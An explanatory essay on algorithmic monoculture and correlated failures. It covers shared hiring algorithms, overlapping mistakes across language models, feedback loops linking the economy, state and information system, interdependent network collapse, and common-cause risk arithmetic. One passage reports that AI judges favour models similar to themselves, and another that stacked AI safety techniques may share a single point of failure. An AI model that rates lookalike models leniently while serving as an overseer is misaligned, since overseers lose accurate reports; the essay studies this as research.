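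If both firms use the algorithm, she gets a job unless it ranks her last, so her chance is 80%. If both use recruiters, the first firm hires her half the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter independently compares her with one mediocre applicant and chooses her 62.5% of the time. Her total chance is 50% + 50% × 62.5%, or about 81%. The firms as a group therefore do slightly better with recruiters, even though recruiters are less accurate than the algorithm.

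Neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiter, though, as each firm's chance of hiring her shows:

| This firm uses | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A recruiter | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| The algorithm | 47.5% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each has a 40% chance of hiring the candidate, compared with 40.6% if both use recruiters. The best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other a recruiter, which gives the candidate an 85% chance of a job, but the firm with the recruiter would do better by switching to the algorithm.

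In this example, the trap occurs only within a narrow range of algorithm accuracy. If the algorithm ranked her first more than 62.5% of the time, two firms sharing it would do better than two firms using recruiters.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm will set this trap, provided two conditions hold. One is that a firm does better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking. The other is

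E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0,

where π₁ and π₂ are the values of the first and second choices in one ranking, and σ₁ is the value of the first choice in an independent, equally accurate ranking. In words, even when another evaluator disagrees about who is best, an evaluator's first choice is still better on average than their second. A firm that hires second then gains from a fresh opinion.

The losses they calculated are mostly small. In one example with two firms, sharing the algorithm reduces the total value of the people hired by about 4%. In another, three firms get 0.551 each instead of 0.552. Some standard models of how evaluators make mistakes produce no loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves for a more general version that firms choosing selfishly get at least half of the best possible total. (This is Robert Kleinberg, while the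 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) But the guarantee assumes that evaluators more often rank a better candidate above a worse one than the reverse. It weakens if they are biased, and with enough bias it disappears. This exception matters because many people worry most about a biased model being used everywhere.

Another common worry is that monoculture shuts the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, mention Kyle Behm, an applicant who was repeatedly rejected and eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm. They reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether or not the firms share an algorithm, so monoculture changes who is excluded but not how many. They take the loss of independent opinions more seriously, although combining many algorithms into one might make up for it.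 They also argue that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find.

The reply works for jobs because the number of jobs is fixed. It works less well for loans or welfare benefits, where a lender or agency can accept everyone who meets its standard. There, a shared mistake can exclude someone from every source of help without letting anyone else in.

### How similar models' mistakes are

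Kim and colleagues tested whether AI models from different companies make different mistakes. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on HELM and 349 on one run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong. On HELM, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among each question's three wrong answers. On Hugging Face, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

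Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. Their measure has the form

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. In a simple version that counts only right and wrong, two models that are each right 90% of the time should agree on 82% of questions (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). If they agreed on 91%, their similarity would be 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model is.

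When models make similar mistakes, it is harder for one to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers, and all nine favoured models that resembled themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model from Meta 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A ministry that uses a second model to review the first may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

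Both studies assume that all the wrong answers to a question are equally likely to be chosen. But if 80% of the models that get a question wrong choose the same answer, and 10% choose each of the other two wrong answers, two independent models would agree 66% of the time when both were wrong (64% + 1% + 1%), more than the 60% on HELM. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed both leaderboards, allowing for how hard each question and answer choice was. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it reversed. Some remained on Hugging Face. The HELM result was inconclusive, because a weakness shared by nearly all the models in a sample looks the same in the statistics as a hard question.

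Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted from the start for wrong answers that tempt many models. They tested 38 newer models on ten benchmarks and, for each pair, used the other 36 models to estimate how often the two would make the same mistake by chance. Pairs still failed together more often than that. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 for the pairs whose writing differed most. These are probably the best current estimates, and they show a much weaker effect than 60% against 33%. They may be somewhat low, because the method attributes a mistake that every model makes to the question rather than to similarity between the models.

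Two models may wrongly refuse the same person a loan because they had similar training or because the case was misleading. The cause makes no difference to that person, but it matters for whether replacing people with AI makes failures more correlated. Misleading cases fool people too, so answering that question requires comparing models with people.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 forecasting questions. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). If two forecasters both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors match on every toss, although neither has made a mistake. The human figures also come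 from a different study, so they may not measure the same thing.

Polling several models helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weak models in the vote may explain part of that gap.

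Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. If 20 firms each interviewed a quarter of the applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Not all of that difference is error, because good recruiters would also agree to some extent about who was a poor fit. In a fuller simulation, where each firm hired one person, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when they used the latest models from different companies, which were more alike than a random selection but accurate enough to make up for it.

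### From shared mistakes to misaligned institutions

Shared model errors make several systems misaligned together only if institutions act on them, the results are worse for people in each system, and nobody corrects those results. A model can get a test question about Colombian law wrong without making any court less answerable to the public. Models can also contribute to misalignment without making errors, since even a model that never made mistakes would let employers do without staff.

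Spiro tested whether people absorb the models' errors, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than we would expect from people learning the truth. This is weak evidence that the errors don't spread, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as its own estimate. Its later forecasts came from around February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long, and were compared with the predictions of models that didn't exist yet. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

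The study also found that human forecasters' biases already resembled the models' before ChatGPT was released. The comparison covers only five topics, but it suggests that models learned some of their mistakes from people. If so, replacing people with models might leave an institution with some of the errors it already had.

Shared models may affect the information system more directly, since people write with them every day. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models a feedback loop in which writers adapt to an LLM's style and later LLMs train on their writing. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that LLMs also make people's perspectives and reasoning more alike. Similar writing isn't necessarily misaligned, because people may like it, but it becomes a problem if it makes them worse at noticing or describing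 what is going wrong.

When a supplier updates a model, researchers could better test the effect of shared technology by comparing institutions that use the model with institutions that use a competitor's. If loan approvals, benefit decisions and news coverage all shifted in the same week, and only among users of the updated model, that would show that shared technology can change separate systems at the same time. To show misalignment, the researchers would also need to choose a measure of harm in advance, such as the share of eligible people refused a benefit.

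Institutions differ in how they use a model, which should make their failures less alike. Tieman and Markou argue that we should compare whole configurations, including instructions, memory and tools. The prediction market experiment showed that instructions can matter. When the researchers told some agents to bet against the truth, those agents' errors had a correlation of −0.33 with the honest agents' errors. But *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that simpler changes, such as making a model's output more random, did little to restore variety. A bank and a newspaper use a model for different purposes, so they may get different errors from it. But if both tell it to cut costs, that shared instruction becomes one of the reasons their failures coincide.

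Fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular purpose, could make models' errors more or less alike. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records might end up with errors that other institutions are unlikely to share. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier findings that equally accurate models can disagree about individual people, so institutions may be able to use different models without losing accuracy. But suppliers' own fine-tuning seems to make models more alike. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with capability among models trained to follow instructions.

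Local laws can stop a shared mistake in one place but not another. However, a shared model can spread corrections as quickly as errors. New York City, for example, requires companies to audit hiring algorithms. If an audit there found a bias and the supplier corrected its model, employers elsewhere would get the correction too.

Human review helps if reviewers have the time and authority to disagree with the model, though they can still take its output into account. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can do far better as a group if they respond strategically to a shared algorithm instead of simply following it. For instance, a firm might interview a lower-ranked candidate because it expects its competitors to pursue the top candidates. But review costs money. If one insurer stops checking its AI system's decisions and cuts its prices, the others will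 be under pressure to stop checking too, and errors that reviewers would have caught could then get through at every company.

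## When coupled failures grow and when they die out

If cheap AI leads firms, ministries and newsrooms to make the same mistakes, customers, voters and readers might correct them within a few years, or the mistakes might reinforce one another and be far worse a decade later. The outcome depends on how fast each system recovers and how much its failures harm the others.

A simple model illustrates how these two quantities interact. Nobody has measured either one for a real economy, state or information system, and the model's numbers are chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

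### Three systems with equal links

Let E, S and I be the misalignment of the economy, the state and the information system, in points above each one's usual level. Each system recovers at a rate r. For example, a firm that cheats its customers loses some of them to competitors, and a newspaper that prints false stories loses readers. Meanwhile, each of the other two systems makes it worse at a rate c. For the economy,

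change in E per year = −rE + c(S + I),

and the other two equations have the same form. If all three systems start out equally misaligned, at x points each, they stay equal, and

change in x per year = (2c − r)x.

With r = 0.30 a year, a shock to all three systems has these effects:

| c (per year) | 2c − r | 2c/r | The shock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.30 | 0 | Halves in 2.3 years |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.67 | Halves in 6.9 years |
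| 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.93 | Halves in 35 years |
| 0.15 | 0 | 1 | Stays the same |
| 0.20 | +0.10 | 1.33 | Doubles every 6.9 years |

In the last row, each system would recover within a few years if the other two were healthy, but together they keep getting worse, so testing each system separately would not reveal the problem.

The ratio 2c/r is the loop gain. If two of the systems stayed one point misaligned permanently, they would push the third system's misalignment up to 2c/r points, where recovery cancels the harm. At c = 0.10, two thirds of a disturbance comes back after each trip round the loop, so the disturbance dies out. At c = 0.20, each trip returns a third more than the last, so the disturbance grows.

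Recovery slows more and more sharply as the gain approaches 1. Raising c from 0.05 to 0.10 lengthens the halving time from 3.5 years to 6.9, and at 0.15 the shock never fades.

### Trouble that starts in one system

If a one-point shock hits only the economy and c = 0.10, the economy starts to recover at once, but the state and the information system get worse for 4.6 years. They peak at about 0.16 points each, and then all three recover.

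At c = 0.20, the beginning looks similar. The economy improves for almost four years, to 0.59 points, while politics and information rise to 0.44. The economy then worsens, and after 11 years it is back where it started and still getting worse. An early recovery where the trouble began is therefore poor evidence that the loop gain is below 1.

The gradual replacement of staff by AI is more like a steady push than a shock. Suppose it adds s points a year to the economy's misalignment. Without links between the systems, the economy settles at 3.3s and the other two don't change. With c = 0.10, the economy settles at 5s and each of the others at 2.5s. The total harm is three times as large even though the loop gain is only 0.67, so a loop can do a lot of damage without running away. If the same push acts on all three systems at once, as a shared AI model might, each settles at 10s.

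Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model a similar loop within the information system. People pick up errors from AI and pass them on, and AI companies then train new models on what people have written. In each period, the errors in society are m times the previous period's, plus b times the AI's own errors, where

m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α and b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ).

Here μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI, and δ is the share of errors that people catch or forget. A regulator filters out a share κ of the AI's errors. α measures how much people and platforms magnify errors by passing them on. Errors die out if m + b is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

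If people get 30% of their information from AI, catch 20% of errors and magnify errors by half (α = 1.5), then without a filter m is 0.84 and b is 0.24. Their sum is 1.08, which is above 1, so errors grow. To stop this, the regulator would have to filter out more than a third of the AI's errors.

However, errors in this example would grow even faster without AI, because m would be 1.2. The equations imply that if α stays the same, AI cannot destabilise a society that would be stable without it, because the AI's errors multiply only when people pass them on. AI could do so only by raising α, for instance through ranking algorithms that promote false stories. The model clearly shows that there is a threshold, but it is weak evidence that AI will push a society across it.

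### When one link works in the opposite direction

All the links so far do harm, but a balancing loop has one that corrects, such as the votes of dismissed workers. With only an economy and a state,

change in E per year = −rE + aS,

change in S per year = −rS + bE.

Misalignment grows if ab is greater than r², which is 0.09 when r is 0.30. As with the loop between money and policy, one strong link isn't enough to cause growth. If a is 0.40 and b is 0.10, their product is 0.04 and shocks die out, even though a is larger than r.

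If b is negative, a misaligned economy makes the state better aligned. The product ab is then negative, and shocks die out however strong the links are, though they may swing back and forth first. With a at 0.40 and b at −0.40, a one-point shock to the economy disappears in about four years. The economy then overshoots and is about 0.12 points better aligned than usual six years after the shock. If b were +0.40, the same shock would eventually grow by about 10% a year.

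This guarantee holds only for two systems. If the correction has to pass through a third, it arrives later and may then be too strong. For example, reporters might take years to uncover an abuse, and voters might then elect a government that punishes companies that have already changed. In a ring of three systems with one reversed link, the swings grow if each link is stronger than 2r, or 0.60 a year, which is twice the strength at which a ring of harmful links would run away.

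A correcting link can also stop working. In *Polarization and tipping points*, Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021) asked why a deadly pandemic hadn't united people across party lines, as the Great Depression and the Second World War had. They simulated a group of people, varied how much disagreement its members would tolerate and how strongly they identified with a party, and then introduced a shared threat. Past certain tipping points, reducing the original causes of polarisation no longer brought the group back together. RPI's *The Tipping Point for Legislative Polarization*, a university article about the research, describes the danger as a level of polarisation at which "a sudden threat will no longer produce collective action".

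In the model of the economy and the state, this would mean b rising from a negative number to zero or above. Shocks that used to die out might then grow, even if nothing about the economy had changed. The simulation shows how this could happen, but not that it has happened in any country.

### When damage weakens repair

So far, the recovery rate r has been a constant that doesn't depend on how misaligned the systems are. This is optimistic, because people use each system to repair the others, and a badly misaligned system is less useful for that. A regulator that has lost its experts takes longer to notice fraud, and a newspaper that has dismissed its reporters takes longer to notice that the regulator is failing.

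Let every point of misalignment lower the recovery rate by 0.1, so that r = 0.3 − 0.1x. If c is 0.10 and the shock hits all three systems equally, then

change in x per year = 0.1x(x − 1).

This is negative when x is below 1 and positive when it is above 1, so small shocks die out and large ones grow. A shock of 0.1 points halves in 7.5 years, while one of 0.9 points takes 24 years to halve. A shock of 1.1 points grows, at first so slowly that it might look stable. It takes 6 years to reach 1.2 and 17 years to reach 2, but only three more years to reach 3, where recovery stops completely.

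When the recovery rate is constant, the damage from two shocks is the sum of the damage each would do alone. This no longer holds when damage weakens repair. A shock of 0.6 is harmless by itself, but a second one within about eight years takes the total above 1. Rudolph and Repenning (2002) describe something similar within organisations in *Disaster Dynamics*. In their model, an organisation can absorb a steady stream of ordinary interruptions to people's plans, but if too many pile up, it starts to amplify the backlog instead of offsetting it.

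The model can also explain why some damage is hard to reverse. At c = 0.10, three systems at 0.8 points are slowly recovering. If the links strengthen to c = 0.12, the threshold drops from 1 to 0.6, and the systems start getting worse. If the links return to their old strength within 7.8 years, the systems start recovering again. After that, x is above the old threshold of 1, so returning the links to c = 0.10 is no longer enough.

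The loss of human skills may make this worse. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) examines a model of financial markets in which risk jumps once enough traders use AI, and falls back only when use has dropped well below that level. In the model, the gap between the two levels is wider when human skills decay faster and when everyone has relied on similar systems for longer. A ministry that dismissed its caseworkers last year could probably hire them back, but in twenty years few people might remember how to do the job.

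#### Disempowerment spirals

The essay *Disempowerment spirals* names this kind of loop, in which a threat weakens someone's capacity to respond to it. Its main example is a city that organised crime gradually takes over. The criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, which gives them more power to do both. HIV is another example, since it destroys the immune system that should fight it.

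The essay divides the capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing a problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it) and coordination (getting people to act together). The economy, the state and the information system each contribute to all three. Voters, for example, need news to notice a problem, money to campaign about it and a working legislature to fix it.

Two of the essay's observations apply directly to societal systems. First, the weakening is usually broad. HIV patients tend to die of other infections that would normally be minor, and a country whose institutions have decayed because of one problem will also handle the next one badly. Second, the point of no return usually comes well before the worst point, while people still have a lot of power. In the model, the threshold is at 1 point, but recovery doesn't stop completely until 3 points.

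The essay says it has no tight argument for its broader claim that most risks of existential catastrophe are partly spirals of this kind. Its examples are also mostly spirals that ran away, though corrupt cities have sometimes cleaned themselves up and people often recover from burnout. To estimate how often spirals run away, we would need a list of threats that began to weaken the response to them, including those that people then defeated.

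#### Evidence from Ecuador's firms

There is more concrete evidence about repair that fails. Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, used tax records to reconstruct who sold to whom among 86,385 firms in Ecuador, and then simulated what would happen if some of them shut down. When a supplier fails, its customers can usually switch to another one. The model expresses how hard this is as

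effective market share = the supplier's normal sales / what its industry can still produce.

A supplier with 5% of its industry's sales is normally easy to replace. If the industry can produce only a tenth of its usual output, the same supplier has an effective share of 50%, and its failure does ten times as much harm to each customer.

In the worst case, two firms failing together reduced total output by 94%, which is 257 times the combined loss of 0.36% if they had failed separately. One was a small supplier of something essential to a very important firm, and the other was a large company in the same industry as the supplier. The important firm could cope with losing its supplier as long as it could buy from other firms in that industry.

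Such pairs are rare. Of two million random pairs, only 0.14% did more than four times the damage of the two separate failures, and across all pairs the average damage rose by 0.71%. Adding up the damage from the separate failures usually gives about the right total.

Links alone don't produce extreme amplification, which also needs a repair mechanism that works for small failures but breaks down in large ones. In a comparable model of bank failures, where nobody can replace a failed bank, two failures together never do more damage than the sum of what each does alone.

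The figures are probably too high, because the model doesn't let firms outbid each other for scarce goods or find suppliers in new industries. The large cascades might also take months to unfold, and in that case Fialkowski and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound. They still expect some amplification as long as firms' adjustments can fail under enough strain.

### Networks that can't work without each other

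Network scientists have studied a more extreme form of dependence, where one part stops working as soon as its partner does. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, consider two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each power station is paired with one computer, and neither works without the other. To keep working, each must also stay connected to the main cluster of its own network.

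If some power stations fail at random, the computers they supply lose power. This breaks the computer network into pieces, and every computer outside the largest piece stops working. The power stations that relied on those computers then fail, which breaks up the power network further. The process continues until the two networks share a working core or nothing is left.

For randomly connected networks, Buldyrev and colleagues calculated what fraction of nodes (here, stations or computers) must survive the initial failure for a core to remain. If each node has k connections on average, it is 1/k for a single network and 2.4554/k for two that depend on each other. The difference is large when k is 4:

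| | Single network | Two interdependent networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nodes that must survive | 25% | 61% |
| Initial failures it can withstand | 75% | 39% |
| Core just before collapse | Almost nothing | 31% of nodes |

The last row may matter most. A single network's core shrinks gradually to nothing, so an operator can see the collapse coming. In an interdependent pair, one more failure can eliminate a core that still contains nearly a third of the nodes.

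Highly connected nodes, or hubs, also lose their protective effect. A single network with a few hubs survives random failures well because most failures miss the hubs. In the interdependent pair, a hub may fail because it relies on a poorly connected partner that fails early. If societies resemble this at all, a large and well-connected institution could be less secure than it looks, for example if a court depends on one small newspaper to bring abuses to light.

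Weaker dependence can make the collapse gradual. In *Interdependent networks* (2010), Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin let only some nodes depend on the other network. When every node in network B needed a partner in network A, the collapse was abrupt only if more than about 21% of A's nodes also needed a partner in B. But this result is for networks with random connections. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) found that if nodes connect only to their neighbours in a grid, any dependence at all makes the collapse abrupt.

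#### When links help

In more realistic models, links between systems can make them more robust. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, simulated the Polish power grid with a communication network that let operators see overloaded lines and reduce the load on them. Every added link reduced robustness in the abstract network model, but in the realistic model more links made the grid more robust, even when power cuts could knock out parts of the communication network. Links did harm only in a version where a communication failure immediately shut down the connected power equipment.

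The abstract model's links carry only failures, while the links in a real grid also carry information that operators use to stop failures. Links between societal systems also do both. For example, a newspaper that depends on advertisers for money can also expose them. Cutting the financial link would protect the newspaper from pressure, but it might also leave it without the money to investigate anyone.

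Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, found that a moderate number of links between two networks can be best for limiting large cascades. In their model, each node collects load until it reaches its capacity, then passes the load to its neighbours, which may overflow in turn. A linked network can absorb some of the excess. When about 7.5% of nodes had a link to the other network, very large cascades in a given network were 70% less common than when there were almost no links. With more links, they became common again, because load flowed back from the other network and because each new link added capacity, which allowed more load to build up.

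The number of links that is best for one network may be bad for the two together. The largest cascades across both networks grew with each added link, mostly because of the extra load. The best number of links can also differ between the networks. When one had more capacity, it did best with links at about 30% of its nodes, while the weaker one did best at about 5%.

A welfare system that absorbs the effects of layoffs plays a role similar to that of the second network. Up to a point, this protects both workers and companies. But if companies lay off more workers because they expect the state to support those workers, the load on the state grows, and a failure there becomes more serious. This is only an analogy, since Brummitt and colleagues did not model anything like a company's decision to lay someone off.

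### Fast systems and slow ones

News can spread in an hour, while a market might take months to change and a constitution decades. *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (Ritchie, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2026) studies how such differences in speed affect a cascade. It models an upstream system that crosses a tipping point, after which it moves to a new state by itself, and a downstream system that the first one influences. The paper's main application is to the climate, where meltwater from Greenland's ice could shut down a large Atlantic current.

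If the link is weak enough, the downstream system never tips. With a stronger link, whether it tips may depend on how fast it responds. When the upstream system pushes only while it is changing, a slow downstream system can pass its threshold for a while and still return. If it goes only a quarter as far past the threshold, it can stay there roughly twice as long. A fast downstream system may tip before the upstream one has finished changing.

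If societal systems behave in the same way, a short media panic would be less likely to bring down a slow-moving court system than a long campaign of milder attacks, while a collapse of the courts could change the news very quickly. However, the model has links in only one direction. Ritchie and colleagues expect that weak links back to the upstream system wouldn't change the results much, but that strong ones would allow much more complicated behaviour.

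The speed of the original change can also matter. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases where an ecosystem adapts to a slow change but collapses if the same change happens quickly. Similarly, a country might cope if AI replaced half of its office workers over forty years, because it would have time to change its taxes and schools, but might not cope if this happened in five. The three-system model leaves out speed, because its result depends only on the sizes of r, c and the shock.

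Slow change also gives people time to act. Hastings and colleagues point out that some systems respond so gradually that quick action can still rescue them after they have passed a threshold, as researchers have argued for coral reefs. In the example of strengthened links, people have 7.8 years for such action.

#### Warning signs

Researchers could, in principle, see a threshold coming, because systems near one recover more slowly from small disturbances. In *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that as this happens, each measurement becomes more like the one before it and the swings get larger. For societies, researchers might check whether trust in the news takes longer to recover after each scandal, or wages after each recession.

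According to Fang and colleagues, the method works mainly when conditions change slowly, and can miss a collapse caused by a random shock or a very fast change. It also needs long records. In the three-system model, a shock at c = 0.14 takes 35 years to halve, so the links would probably have changed by the time researchers had watched a few shocks fade.

### What doesn't carry over to societies

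The network models count parts that have stopped working. A misaligned institution usually still works, but it serves the wrong people. A surveillance agency well connected to every ministry and newspaper would count as very healthy in Buldyrev and colleagues' model. The numbers from these models, such as 2.4554, therefore don't measure how many institutions a society can safely lose to misalignment.

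People can also see a failure coming and change the links themselves, which power stations can't do. Legislators might pass a law before an expected scandal breaks, and companies might lobby against the law before it passes. Such changes could lower or raise the loop gain, and they mean r and c wouldn't stay constant for long. Recovery also might not come from a strong pull back to normal. *Near critical interior dynamics in a model of state society interaction* (2026) describes a balance between state and society that depends on continuous adjustment by both sides. If real countries stay balanced this way, r is small, and fairly weak links could push the loop gain above 1.

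The linear model also becomes inaccurate when misalignment gets large, because real misalignment can't double every 6.9 years forever. We can use it to predict whether a small disturbance will grow, but not whether the growth will level off at slightly worse news and slightly lower wages or end in permanent disempowerment.

Researchers could estimate the gain of a loop even though the misalignment of an economy and of a state have no common unit. If we score the economy out of 1,000 instead of 100, a becomes ten times as large and b becomes a tenth as large, so ab/r² stays the same. Researchers therefore wouldn't need to decide how many points of bad government are as bad as a point of low wages, but they would still have to measure both links and the recovery rates in the same country over the same years.

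## Why correlated failures are more dangerous, and when they are not

Kulveit and colleagues think people would probably lose power if the economy, the state and the information system all became misaligned, "especially in a correlated way". Correlation by itself doesn't make any system more likely to fail; it only changes which failures coincide. That can raise the risk, because failures seem to do more damage when they happen together, but in some cases it lowers the risk.

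Suppose each of the three systems has a 10% chance of failing badly over some period. Nobody knows the real figures, but we can keep the 10% fixed and see what happens as the failures become more correlated.

### If the systems back each other up

Suppose first that a disaster happens only if all three systems fail, because people can use any working system to repair the others. If the failures are independent, the chance of a disaster is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all three systems fail or none does, the chance is 0.1, a hundred times as high.

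Reliability engineers have a simple way to calculate what happens in between, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, their course slides for engineers, call it perhaps the most widely used approach across industries. The model divides each component's failures into independent ones and ones with a common cause that disables every component at once. The share with a common cause is β. If each of three components fails with probability p, then

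P(all three fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]³.

If β is a fifth and p is 0.1, this gives 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 0.02, twenty times the risk if all failures were independent. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Halving the chance of the common cause would therefore cut the joint risk almost in half, while halving each system's independent failures would hardly change it. Adding a fourth system with the same weakness wouldn't help much either, because the common cause would disable that one too.

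A fifth is high by engineering standards. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, a checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the component, while an older checklist goes up to 30% for the worst designs. Even at 1%, the chance that all three fail is double what it would be if the failures were independent, and at 10% it is about eleven times what it would be.

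Engineers can lower β by giving components different designs, locations and maintenance staff, but nobody designed the economy and the state to fail separately. The same wealthy people may influence both, and both increasingly use AI models, which can share mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which 48 versions of a program written by AI coding agents shared mistakes. A β of one fifth is therefore not absurd for societal systems, but nobody has measured it.

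Assuming independence is even riskier when there are many safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten AI safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if they are independent, and one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Under the beta-factor model, if just 1% of each technique's failures have a common cause, all ten fail together about one time in a thousand. If 10% do, all ten fail together about one time in a hundred. Dung and Mai also compared seven real techniques and tentatively concluded, from theoretical analysis rather than an experiment, that many of their weaknesses are shared.

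The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every component, but in a society, cheap AI might transform companies and newsrooms while a cautious civil service keeps its staff. The model would then overestimate the chance of joint failure. It could also underestimate that chance, because engineers usually don't count a failure as having a common cause if another component's failure led to it. A parliament that companies have captured would therefore not count towards β, although it adds to the chance that the economy and the state fail together.

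Failures can also coincide less often than they would if they were independent. If mass layoffs make voters watch their government more closely, the state is less likely to fail when the economy does. In the extreme case, no two systems ever fail together, so the chance of losing all three is zero. Systems that back each other up are therefore safer when the failure of one makes the others less likely to fail than when they fail independently.

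### If any one failure is enough

Now suppose that one failure is enough to cause a disaster. A government can massacre its own citizens, for example, even if the country's companies and newspapers serve people well. If each of the three systems has a 0.1 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 when failures are independent, but only 0.1 when they are perfectly correlated. Correlation lowers the risk because the failures happen together rather than separately.

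| A disaster happens if | Independent | A fifth of failures shared | Perfectly correlated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three fail | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% |
| At least two fail | 2.8% | 3.9% | 10% |
| At least one fails | 27.1% | 24.1% | 10% |

Research on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, often assumes that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, has a chapter on how such risks compare and combine. The book uses the term "total existential risk" for the chance that an existential catastrophe of any kind happens. The encyclopedia entry *Total existential risk* explains that we can compare particular risks by how much they contribute to this total, provided the catastrophes would be about equally bad. *A critique of The Precipice* questions several other parts of the chapter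 but praises its mathematics for bringing out some counterintuitive results.

It is easy to miscalculate how risks combine. Three independent risks of 10% give a 27.1% chance of at least one disaster, rather than 30%, because sometimes more than one happens. Eliminating one risk lowers the total to 19%, a reduction of only 8.1 percentage points, since another disaster might have happened anyway. If the three risks are perfectly correlated, eliminating one leaves the chance of disaster at 10%, because the other two still happen together.

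The opposite is true of systems that back each other up. Making one system completely reliable prevents the disaster, which lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points if failures are independent, but by 10 percentage points if they are perfectly correlated. So a court or newspaper that would keep working through whatever made the others fail could be extremely valuable, but only if it can do something about their failures.

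The assumption that all disasters are equally bad is also less plausible for societal systems than for existential catastrophes. A country with a dishonest press, for example, is in less trouble than one whose army has turned on the population.

#### When a common cause adds to the risk

Correlation lowers the risk of at least one failure only when shared failures replace independent ones. A new common cause may instead add to the failures that would have happened anyway. Suppose the three systems each keep their independent 10% risk of failure, and AI adds a 2% chance that they all fail together. The chance of at least one failure rises from 27.1% to 28.6%, and the chance of all three failing rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. Because both risks rise, the added cause is bad whether or not the systems back each other up.

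AI could also make each system more reliable. Suppose a single AI model replaced three independent safeguards that each failed 10% of the time. If all three had to fail to cause a disaster, the model would be safer only if it failed less than once in a thousand times. If one failure were enough, it would be safer even if it failed a quarter of the time.

### If harm grows faster than the number of failures

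Most failures do some harm by themselves and more in combination. Suppose the harm equals the square of the number of failures, so that one failure does 1 unit of harm, two do 4 and three do 9. If failures are independent, there is a 24.3% chance of exactly one, a 2.7% chance of exactly two and a 0.1% chance of three. The expected harm, which is the average over all the possible outcomes, is

0.243 × 1 + 0.027 × 4 + 0.001 × 9 = 0.36.

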